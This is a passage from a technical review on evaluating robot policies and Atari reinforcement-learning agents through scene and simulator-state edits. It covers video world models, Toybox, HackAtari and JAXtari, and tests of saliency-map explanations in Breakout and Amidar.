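| Large distractor | One of five soft toys, 10–12 inches long | Among the smallest |
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Larger |
| Object to handle | One of five unfamiliar objects, with a new instruction | Largest |

The real trials broadly agreed with the predictions. Predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. This is the average of the most serious ordering mistake for each condition, measured by the real difference in success. A perfect ranking would score 0, so the model must have tied or misordered at least one pair. With only four kinds of change, neither figure is very precise. The project, including tests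 of ordinary scenes, involved more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy.

The last kind of change is hard to interpret because it alters both the picture and the instruction. In one generated video, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the robot reached for a banana. The researchers found many such cases and concluded that the policy tends to reach for familiar objects. The policy may have failed to recognise the brush or to connect the word with it. Testing the new object with the old instruction would help to distinguish these explanations.

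Edited scenes are also useful where real tests would be dangerous. In one edited scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The robot behaved the same way when researchers recreated these scenes with props.

### Between an image edit and a state edit

After an ordinary observation edit, the next frame comes from the real scene, and after a state edit it comes from the simulator. A video model instead draws the next frame, xₜ₊₁, from a learned distribution that depends on the recent frames and the robot's action, aₜ:

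xₜ₊₁ ~ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, aₜ)

The inserted object can therefore stay in the scene, block the arm or fall over when the gripper hits it. The policy's actions affect what it observes next, as they would after a state edit. But the model has learned from videos how objects usually behave. It has no separate variable for the object's position or mass that a researcher could read or set, and no rule that requires the object to keep existing. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), lists objects that appear, vanish or deform against the laws of physics among the main problems with these models. Choromanski and colleagues show an example in which a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else.

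Newer models run for much longer than 8 seconds. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, report stable video for more than 10 minutes. They also find that the success rates of imitation-trained policies in the model correlate strongly with their real success rates. But the model discards its oldest frames as it runs, so if an object stays hidden behind another for long enough, the model may retain no information that the object is there, whereas a simulator would still store its position.

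### Where the generated videos fail

A video model can predict a robot's success rate well and still be wrong about why the robot fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one case, the real robot grasped a cloth and dropped it, but in the generated video it tried to grasp the basket. Both attempts failed, but a researcher who watched only the video would conclude that the policy had chosen the wrong target. The claim that a policy prefers bananas to brushes is also about which target it chooses, so it needs checking in real trials.

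They also made small state edits in the simulators, moving, turning or resizing an object, and looked for pairs of nearby settings between which a policy's success rate dropped. Then they ran the same policy from the corresponding settings in each video model. Suppose success falls from 80% to 30% in the simulator when a basket moves a few centimetres, but only from 75% to 65% in the video model. The video model's change is in the right direction but 40 points too small. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the video models' responses understated the change.

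That is a serious problem for anyone using a video model to test whether an object's position matters. However, the 95.2% figure comes from pairs chosen because success dropped between them in the simulator. A video model that showed the same drop slightly further along would also count as understating it, so the models may be more sensitive to position than the figure suggests.

Many of the errors begin when the robot touches something. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that generated scenes were usually stable before contact, but objects could fall apart or change shape afterward. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline video model often showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points. The baseline overestimated success, while Veo underestimated it, so researchers can't apply the same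 correction to every model.

Despite these errors, video models can rank policies very well. Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies in a video model and found a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. When they edited the starting pictures to show eight extreme settings, such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, the correlation was still 0.970. Because the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, this result shows that the edits hardly changed the video model's ranking of the policies, but not that the ranking would be right in a real mine.

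### Rebuilding the scene as a simulator

Another way to edit a real scene is to build the missing state file first. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns a single video of a tabletop into a physics simulator. The system estimates the distance to each point in the picture, then picks out the objects one at a time. It uses in-painting to remove each object from both the picture and the distance map before picking out the next, which uncovers whatever was behind it. Other models turn the cut-out objects into 3D shapes and place them in the scene. A model that reads images and text assigns each object's mass and friction, and a physics program separates any objects that overlap.

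The researcher can then move a mug, and the renderer draws it from every camera with the correct size and overlap. Anything that was leaning on the mug falls. The system can also vary the scene automatically by replacing objects with others that have the same use, rearranging them or proposing new tasks. Rebuilding each object takes about 5 minutes.

Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real success on seven tasks with five types of policy. Some were general-purpose robot policies used as they were, and others had trained further on 50 real demonstrations per task. The average correlation was 0.911, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018. This test used unaltered copies of real scenes, so it was easier than Veo's test on edited scenes, where the figures look worse.

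Policies trained on altered simulator scenes, in which objects had been replaced, did better with unfamiliar real objects, by 50 percentage points on a task that involved putting a pot on a stove. So the altered scenes teach policies something useful about real objects, but this doesn't establish that a policy would respond to a particular edit the same way in the real scene.

Some in-painting errors remain. If the system guesses the hidden side of a block wrongly, the simulator will contain a block of the wrong shape, drawn consistently from every angle. The system also has to guess mass from appearance, and a full carton can look like an empty one. But the simulator stores mass as a number, so a researcher can try several values and see whether the robot's behaviour depends on them.

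## Editing the state inside the simulator

To move an object in an Atari game, a researcher has to find the variable that holds its position and overwrite it. Three software systems make this practical. Toybox and JAXtari are rewritten versions of the games with readable variables, while HackAtari changes the memory of the original games.

### Toybox

Tosch and colleagues rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders for Toybox. Each game keeps its data in two records. Config holds settings that normally stay fixed during an episode, and State holds everything that can change between frames. To make an edit, the researcher pauses the game, exports the state, changes it and resumes play from the changed version. In one example, a few lines of code replace all of Amidar's enemies with five that chase the player on sight.

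In an earlier paper on Toybox, Tosch and colleagues used state edits to test two Breakout agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. They launched the ball at many angles that the agents might never have encountered in training. The agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 trials from every angle except horizontal, where scoring is impossible. It had some trouble with vertical launches, because it sometimes kept bouncing the ball straight up off the centre of the paddle and made no progress.

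Tosch and colleagues also deleted every brick but one, and repeated this for each brick in the wall. The median time to hit the remaining brick ranged from about 20 steps to about 400, with no obvious pattern. The agents seem to be poor at aiming, but the researchers also suggest that the agents may have memorised a sequence of actions, or learned only to keep the ball in play.

### HackAtari

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) edits the original games instead. It runs the original program in an emulator and overwrites chosen cells of the program's memory. Earlier projects had worked out what many of these cells hold. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing 0 in all of them turns every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move. Writing the same number in all of these cells gives the cars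 the same speed, so they travel in a column.

Some memory cells only hold copies of values stored in other cells. Pong stores the height of the opposing paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle. The game ignores a new value in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step.

HackAtari can make its changes when a game starts or after every step. In the Pong variant Lazy Enemy, it checks at every step whether the ball is moving towards the agent. If so, it returns the opposing paddle to its previous position, so the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the agent hits it back.

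By 2025 the HackAtari collection had grown to more than 224 variants of more than 33 games. Its state edits can change only what is stored in the game's memory. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are not in the memory. It can also swap colours in the finished image of any game, which changes the observation rather than the simulator's state.

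### JAXtari

JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, lets researchers intervene at two points. An internal modification changes the game's code before the software builds the game, and a post-step modification changes the state after each step of play.

Both internal and post-step modifications can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo. The internal modification replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing, while the post-step modification keeps the original function and deletes the monkeys after every step. Internal modifications can also move the ladders, replace a thrown coconut with a larger fireball, or take points away for punching.

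| System | What the researcher edits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Toybox | The settings and state of a rewritten game | Only three games, and only the first level of Space Invaders |
| HackAtari | Memory cells of the original game | Only what the memory holds, and only after someone finds the right cell |
| JAXtari | The code, pictures and state of a rewritten game | Not all of the usual 57 Atari games, and possible differences from the originals |

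Some JAXtari games, including Amidar, have no ready-made modifications yet, though researchers can write their own.

### Changing a state or changing the rules

Moving the opposing paddle once in Pong changes the current state but not the rules. Lazy Enemy changes the rules, because the opponent behaves differently for the whole game. Witty and colleagues treat these as different tests, and would call the second a test of transfer learning, or how well an agent applies what it has learned to a new task. After a single edit, the agent may soon return to familiar states, where what it learned still works. After a rule change, it may never return to those states, and the best way to play may be different.

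Most of the large experiments with HackAtari and JAXtari change the rules or the pictures for a whole game, so they test several things at once. Single edits are therefore easier to interpret as tests of what an agent tracks.

### Three classes of edit

Atrey and colleagues classify edits by whether they change the pixels, the game state and the "semantic concepts" the researcher is interested in. A semantic concept is something a person would recognise in the game, such as a ball heading for the paddle.

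| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes by accident | Teleporting the player to a new position |

A semantics-preserving edit is useful because researchers can predict how the agent should respond to it. Suppose a Breakout agent responds only to where the ball is relative to its paddle. If a researcher reflects the ball, the paddle and the bricks from left to right, the agent should make the same moves with left and right exchanged. If it does something else, it must be responding to something the reflection changed, such as which side of the screen the ball is on.

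An edit's class depends on the research question. Moving the Pong ball 20 pixels towards the agent's paddle leaves the ball's height unchanged, so the edit is semantics-preserving for a researcher studying height. But if the ball travels 3 pixels per decision, it now arrives almost seven decisions sooner. For a researcher studying how the agent times its moves, the edit is fat-hand unless the researcher intended to change the timing.

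Two useful edits don't fit the table. Painting the ball in a new place changes the pixels and the concept but not the game state. Moving the ball in the simulator to see whether the agent follows it changes all three, as a fat-hand edit does, but here the researcher meant to change that concept and kept the other relevant ones fixed. This kind of edit is needed to show that an agent tracks something.

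### How state edits go wrong

Keeping everything else fixed is hard, because moving one object changes its distance from all the others. Amidar has six moving figures, the player and five enemies, so there are 15 distances between pairs. Moving the player changes five of them. If the agent then turns left instead of right, any of those five changes could be the reason. Moving all six figures together would preserve the 15 distances but change how far each figure is from the edge of the board. A researcher can get around this by moving the player to many places and checking which distance best predicts the agent's choice.

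The game may also undo the edit, as when a displaced Amidar enemy jumps back to its stored route. Toybox can replace the stored routes with other rules. Tosch and colleagues tried three: a simple bouncing rule that the original game was said to follow, random turns at each junction, and pursuit of the player on sight. They placed the enemies close to the player at the start of the game. The agent did surprisingly well because it immediately used its jumps to get past them. When the researchers removed the jumps, the player died quickly under all three new rules but not with the stored routes.

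Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and might have memorised the enemies' paths. But in the test with stored routes, the enemies would have immediately jumped away from the player. The agent may have survived because no enemies were nearby, so this test alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

A rewritten game may also differ from the original. The earlier Toybox paper says that matching the Atari games bug for bug is nearly impossible. Tosch and colleagues therefore compared how well agents learned to play the two versions. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms in both versions of each game and found broadly similar performance.

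For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues used language models to help check the code. One model wrote a specification of each game from its manual and official documentation, and another compared the new code with that specification. People then played the old and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, and reversing a floe's direction normally removes a block from the igloo. The check flagged code that removed no block once the igloo was complete, and the human testers confirmed that the original game does the same.

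Small differences in timing and collisions may remain, and they matter because trained agents are very sensitive to detail. According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent trained in one version of a game can't be expected to play directly in an independently written one. A researcher who uses JAXtari therefore usually has to train a new agent there, and the results apply to that agent. HackAtari is the safer choice for studying an agent already trained on the original game.

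### Five edits to Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran the first detailed experiments with state edits in 2018, testing agents in their own version of Amidar. The player earns points the first time it travels along each of the board's 88 line segments. The episode ends when an enemy catches the player. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Witty and colleagues made five kinds of edit, always before play began. For each kind, they also trained a separate benchmark agent in the edited game to find out how much reward an agent could earn there.

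| Edit | Benchmark agent's reward, compared with the ordinary agent in the normal game |
|---|---|
| Add a vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1–20 steps along its route | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four line segments | 77% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |

Filling in segments and moving the player's starting position hurt the ordinary agent most. The player mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the player had travelled along a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though the agent had one fewer segment left to fill.

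These two edits did not make the game much harder, since benchmark agents trained with them earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward. The ordinary agent's collapse therefore came mostly from a failure to generalise. The benchmark agent's 14% with enemies removed is puzzling, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Its training may have gone wrong, in which case its score is a poor guide to what other agents could have earned.

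The network's predictions of future reward were about right on average in normal games, but always too high after the edits. Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the network's last layer on edited states with its activity on training states. The edited states that caused the worst play also produced the activity furthest from anything in training, so the agent was probably not mistaking these boards for familiar ones.

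An agent that always starts Amidar in the same position, with enemies on fixed routes, can do well by learning something close to a single route. It might then use the filled segments to track its progress along that route. Consistent with this explanation, agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in all the edited games. Training for longer made generalisation slightly worse, but shrinking some of the network's layers improved it.

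### Simplified games and human players

Witty and colleagues tested one type of agent in one game, while Blüml and colleagues tested six training algorithms on HackAtari variants of 17 games. Their full list contains 32 variants, though one passage in the paper gives the number as 30. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second, and none had trained on the variants.

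The variants were mostly simplifications, or changes that should make little difference to a person. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. They report 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variant for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and clearly in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. People always played the variant last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, few of the variants can have been much harder for people than the originals.

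The agents usually did far worse after the changes. The table gives typical scores before and after each change for DQN, PPO and IMPALA. PPO adjusts the policy directly, while IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game and here used a more complex network.

| Variant | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's fighter coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
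| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway, cars stopped on the road | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculate the performance change:

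PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the agent's score in the original game and R is the score from random play. M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variant. For example, DQN's score in Freeway fell from 27 to 10 when all the cars were black. Random play scores about 0 in both versions, so the performance change is (10 − 27) / 27, or −63%.

IMPALA did best of the six algorithms, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. But some scores rose. When the flying enemies in the shooting game Star Gunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106. Large falls were common, but the claim that agents "systematically" fail on simpler games is a little too strong.

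Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected these agents. One kind, which uses a decision tree to choose actions, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay still caused large falls in performance, so difficulty in recognising objects can't fully explain them.

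Delfosse and colleagues found a similar pattern in JAXtari. They trained three PPO agents on each of 15 games, for 10 million steps per agent, and tested them on modified versions. Scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications and purely visual changes, and rarely improved. This suggests that the earlier results were not just a side effect of overwriting an old game's memory, although many of the same researchers worked on both projects.

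### Why a lower score doesn't identify the cause

If an agent's score falls after an edit, the edit must have changed something that affects the score, but the agent may not track it. In Kangaroo, the monkeys are a danger but also a source of points. The *HackAtari* paper reports that fighting them earns 4.5 times as much as rescuing the joey, which is the goal described in the game's manual. An agent that had learned to stand on the first floor and punch would lose nearly all its points after an edit that removed the monkeys, even if it behaved exactly as before.

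As in Amidar, training an agent on the edited game helps explain the fall in score. In HackAtari's early tests, a PPO agent trained for 10 million frames on Kangaroo without dangers also scored 0, while people averaged 12,200. The agent may never have come across the joey by chance, and so never received the reward for rescuing it. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, an agent trained in the original maze scored 2,312 there and 456 in a new maze, while an agent trained in the new maze scored 2,228 there. The new maze was no harder to learn, so the first agent's score fell because it relied on something specific to the old one.

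Even then, the score doesn't show whether the agent relied on the shape of the maze, the positions of the pellets or a memorised route. In Boxing, the agents receive greyscale images, so colouring the agent's fighter red only makes it lighter or darker. The agent may have lost track of its own fighter, mistaken it for the opponent, or responded badly to an unfamiliar picture. A tester could try to separate these explanations by recolouring the opponent instead, or by changing the fighter's brightness a little at a time.

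Comparing two related edits can rule out some explanations. Blüml and colleagues made two edits to Freeway, one that stopped the cars on the road and one that stopped them at the edge.

| Agent | Original game | Cars stopped on the road | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

The lack of movement alone can't explain the fall in PPO's score, because PPO scored higher than normal when the cars stopped at the edge. Perhaps PPO waits for any car in its path to move on. IMPALA had the opposite pattern, so it must depend on something else. To find out what, a researcher could place one stopped car at a time in different positions and record whether the agent moves forwards next.

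An agent's behaviour is often more informative than its score. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two or all three of them and recorded where the agent's ship spent its time. The agent kept to the same parts of the screen in every case. This is fairly direct evidence that their agent did not choose its position for shelter, regardless of its score.

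Delfosse and colleagues warn that a modification may change the objective or the best policy, and they recommend reporting changes to pictures, rules and rewards separately. For example, if a JAXtari game takes points away for shooting, an agent that keeps shooting will score badly even if it perceives everything correctly.

### Rewinding and branching

Déletang and colleagues describe a more systematic way to find out what an agent depends on. Their simulator records a whole run, including the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events. A run can then be written as a set of equations with no remaining randomness:

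wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)

aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Here w is the state of the world, o the observation, m the agent's memory, a the action and ω the random seed. The researcher can rewind to any step, change one of these, and continue the run as a new branch. If the seed stays the same, any difference between the new branch and the original run must come from the edit.

The researcher next draws a small causal graph of the features that might matter, such as the type of floor and the location of a reward. The researcher estimates the graph's probabilities from many simulated runs, usually 1,000, and can then calculate the effect of setting one feature while the others vary as usual.

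In the T-shaped maze, for instance, let T be the side the agent chooses, R the side with the reward pill, and F the type of floor. The effect of putting the pill on the left is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

This averages the agent's choices over both types of floor. For the agent that had learned to follow the floor, the average was 0.536. When the pill was on the left and the floor also pointed left, this agent went left with probability 0.996. If both floors are equally common, then ½ × 0.996 + ½ × p = 0.536, where p is the probability that the agent went to the pill on the left when the floor pointed right. This gives a p of about 0.08.

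Déletang and colleagues would have learned much less from the reward alone. They would have seen the agent earn it in about half the runs instead of nearly all of them, which could equally mean that the agent had started choosing at random. They could rule that out because they also varied the floor.

The researchers used a mid-run edit to study memory. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates whether the agent should turn left or right at the far end. The agent can see only the squares next to it, so the patch is out of sight by the time it has to turn. Two agents almost always turned correctly, although only one had internal memory. The researchers suspected that the other was walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position as a reminder.

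After three steps, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with internal memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without it did so with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, so it was relying on its position.

Another experiment concerns an unknown agent's preference between a red pill and a green pill. Two identical rooms each contain one of each, and a gate opens at random to one of the rooms. The agent enters the open room and takes the red pill. To find out whether it would also have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened, a researcher with access to the simulator and the agent could rewind the simulation, open the other gate and watch.

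Déletang and colleagues asked what they could infer without that access. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. After seeing it take a red pill, they calculated a probability of 0.996 that it preferred red and 0.992 that it would have taken red in the other room. The second probability is slightly lower because even a red-preferring agent has a small chance of taking green (0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992).

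The calculation allows for only two types of agent, but a third type that ignores colour and always takes the pill in a certain position could have produced the same observation. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences depend on knowing a suitable population of agents and can't be checked directly. With the simulator, an experimenter can easily check by rewinding the run, swapping the two pills, and seeing whether the agent still takes the red one.

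## Saliency claims tested by state edits

Researchers who publish a saliency map of an agent usually add an explanation, for example that the agent is aiming at a particular target. They can test this explanation with a state edit that moves the target, then see what changes. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how often researchers had tested such explanations. They started from 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blurring maps, object maps, and attention maps (which come from networks with a built-in step that weights each part of the image). In 11 of these papers, they found 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent.

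All 46 claims were based on reading the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Two of these were Annasamy and Sycara's claims, which they tested with the extra pellet and the upside-down formation of ships. The third was that a Seaquest agent seemed not to understand that it had to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers let the agent play several more games and found that it usually died by suffocating, not by hitting enemies. Nobody had tested any of the 46 claims by editing a simulator's state.

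The proportion of three in 46 depends heavily on one paper, which contributed 17 of the claims and tested none of them. Two of the 11 papers included a further test, which is still a low proportion, though the survey covers only work published up to 2019.

### From a heat map to a testable claim

Some of the claims would be hard to test in any way. One paper in the survey describes a Seaquest diver as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at", and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. They recommend writing every claim in the same form:

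{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The concepts are things a person would recognise on the screen, such as bricks or enemies. The representation is what the network has supposedly learned to extract from the pixels, and the behaviour is a pattern of actions over many frames. In this form, the claim about the diver might be "divers are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to treat divers as enemies, resulting in shots at divers". A researcher could test this by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same position and checking whether the agent acts the same way.

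Atrey and colleagues reason that because a trained network is fixed, the link between what it has learned and what its saliency map highlights should also be fixed. If the map is bright around an object because the agent has learned something about that object, the bright area should move with the object when a researcher moves it. They measure an object's saliency as the map's average value over a small box around the object.

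This procedure is a more direct test of whether the saliency map supports the explanation than of whether the explanation is true. Suppose an agent avoids nearby enemies, but the map is no brighter for near enemies than for far ones. The map would then be poor evidence of avoidance, even though the explanation is correct. To find out whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, a researcher has to record what it does.

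Atrey and colleagues tested three claims, two about Amidar and one about Breakout. They trained the agents for 40 million iterations with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of future reward together. The Breakout claim, about tunnels, was already well known. They based the two Amidar claims on their own agents' saliency maps, not on the 46 claims in the survey. The results therefore show that plausible explanations can fail when tested, but they don't show how many of the published explanations would fail.

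### The Breakout tunnel

A good Breakout player can clear a column of bricks to make a tunnel. The ball then passes through and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, destroying many bricks quickly. Trained agents often do this, and it became one of the best-known examples of an agent apparently discovering a strategy. Saliency maps seemed to support this interpretation. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, after which the location of the tunnel stays salient until the tunnel is finished.

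In the template, the claim is that bricks are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in moves that send the ball towards it. Atrey and colleagues began with a frame in which the map was bright around the tunnel, then edited the simulator's state in four ways:

- They reflected the bricks from left to right.
- They reflected the bricks, the ball and the paddle together.
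- They shifted the bricks sideways by different distances.
- They shifted the bricks, the ball and the paddle to the left.

If the agent had a general idea of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. Reflecting or shifting the whole scene didn't preserve the pattern either, even though the ball, paddle and tunnel stayed in the same arrangement. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended on location. The tunnel had formed in a part of the screen that was salient anyway, or at least its saliency was hard to separate from that of its location.

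This is good evidence against the broad claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. But the comparison relies on example maps judged by eye, and it doesn't include where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs on the right may never have seen a tunnel on the left, and it could still aim at the one on the right. Older frames showing the original wall could also have affected the map.

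Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made these edits in the pixels, but recording where the ball goes next would require making the hole in the wall in the simulator state.

Tosch and colleagues ran that kind of behavioural test in Toybox. They took one brick at a time and removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that one more hit would complete. The rest of the wall stayed in place, unlike in their test with a single brick on an empty board. They then measured how many steps a PPO agent, trained for 50 million steps, took to hit the remaining brick.

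The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. The remaining bricks took about the same time. Tosch and colleagues had expected an agent that could build tunnels to show some symmetry, for instance between the left and right sides, but found none. When they watched the agent play, it sent the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

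The lack of symmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. A human player might also prefer one side, and a brick at the top of a narrow shaft is harder to hit than one at the bottom, even for a player aiming for it. It would be useful to compare how long the agent takes to hit the same brick when the wall is complete. If opening the rest of the column hardly changed where the agent sent the ball, the agent would be ignoring the tunnel. The agent kept hitting the ball to the same places, which suggests more directly that it ignores the tunnel.

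Nikulin and colleagues anticipated this result in one of the claims in the survey. They suggested in 2019 that one of their Breakout agents had no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and just struck wherever it had managed to strike before. An agent with that habit would produce tunnels, and a saliency map of its play might well be bright around them. Tosch and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than they fit deliberate aiming, although they come from a different agent.

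### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the saliency maps of Atrey and colleagues' agent were nearly always bright around the player's character, as expected. More surprisingly, the score display was often just as bright. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves will see the same score at the same point in every game and could use it to tell how far along its route it is. From the score's salience, Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide to the board, resulting in similar paths from game to game.

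They tested it by changing the displayed score in four ways during play. For each edit, they averaged the results of 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of the game and measured the saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score. They calculated the correlation over time between the change in reward compared with unedited play and the change in the score's saliency. The correlations below are for object maps.

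| Edit | What happens to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 6.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

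All four edits changed the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in unedited play. From the maps alone, a viewer could hardly have told that the agent was playing worse, or which edit hurt its play most. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency underdetermines the agent's behaviour, meaning that the same map is compatible with very different play.

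Their main text calls the correlations insignificant for all but one edit, but the p-values in the appendix are significant for all but one. This discrepancy matters less than it might seem, because even the largest correlation, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The p-values also match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, which they aren't, because consecutive steps of a game are similar. After an early death, the researchers also set the saliency to zero and kept the reward at its last value, so deaths lowered both measures together. That alone could produce a positive correlation. For blurring maps, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

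The changes in reward support part of the original hypothesis. When the displayed score changed but the maze and the enemies did not, the agent played differently. The agent therefore responds to the display, and the saliency map correctly highlighted it. The evidence is weaker for the second half of the hypothesis, that the agent uses the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers as the edits that degraded performance. But a score that never changes, or one that counts down from 3,000, is just as useless for tracking position along a route. If the agent relied on the score as a guide, those edits should have been about as harmful. Perhaps sudden changes in the digits disturb the network, whatever the digits mean.

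This is technically a state edit, but it changes little besides the picture. Painting the false score onto every frame would give the agent exactly the same input. If nothing else in the game depends on the score, the game would also continue exactly as it does after the state edit, which is not true of most image edits.

The survey includes a similar 2016 claim that a DQN agent playing Breakout based its estimates of future reward on the score pixels. The researchers suggested training a new agent that couldn't see the score. That would show whether an agent can manage without it, but an edit like Atrey and colleagues' tests the agent that has already learned to use it.

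### Enemies moved nearer and farther

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player. The natural explanation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

They first checked the pattern in ordinary play, recording each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) for 1,000 frames of one episode. Then they edited the state at each step, moving the salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away, and measured the saliency again. The table gives the slope of the line relating saliency to distance. A negative slope means nearer enemies are more salient. The two kinds of map have different scales, so slopes can't be compared between them.

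| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blurring map, ordinary play | Blurring map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.052 | −0.374 |
| 2 | −0.001 | 0.013 | −0.043 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.008 | −0.065 | −0.039 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.103 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.001 | −0.033 | −0.062 | −0.083 |

The slopes for object maps were close to zero, and none of those from the edited states was statistically significant. The slopes for gradient maps were exactly zero after the edits. Atrey and colleagues concluded that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency, and that people who see the pattern are probably seeing a spurious correlation.

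In ordinary play, all five enemies were significantly more salient on the blurring maps when they were near, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the effect was significant only for enemy 1. Something else in ordinary play may make near enemies salient, or the experiment may have been too small. The reported correlations and p-values imply roughly 400 observations for enemy 1 but a little over 100 for enemy 2.

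Enemy 4's slope on the object maps, for example, was −0.008 in ordinary play, which was highly significant. After the edits it was slightly steeper, at −0.011, but the p-value was 0.75. The experiment therefore can't rule out that distance has the same effect on saliency as in ordinary play, though it does rule out the strong, obvious effect a viewer might imagine from watching the maps.

The moved enemies may also have appeared to jump between frames in the stack, and the network's response to the jump might hide its response to distance.

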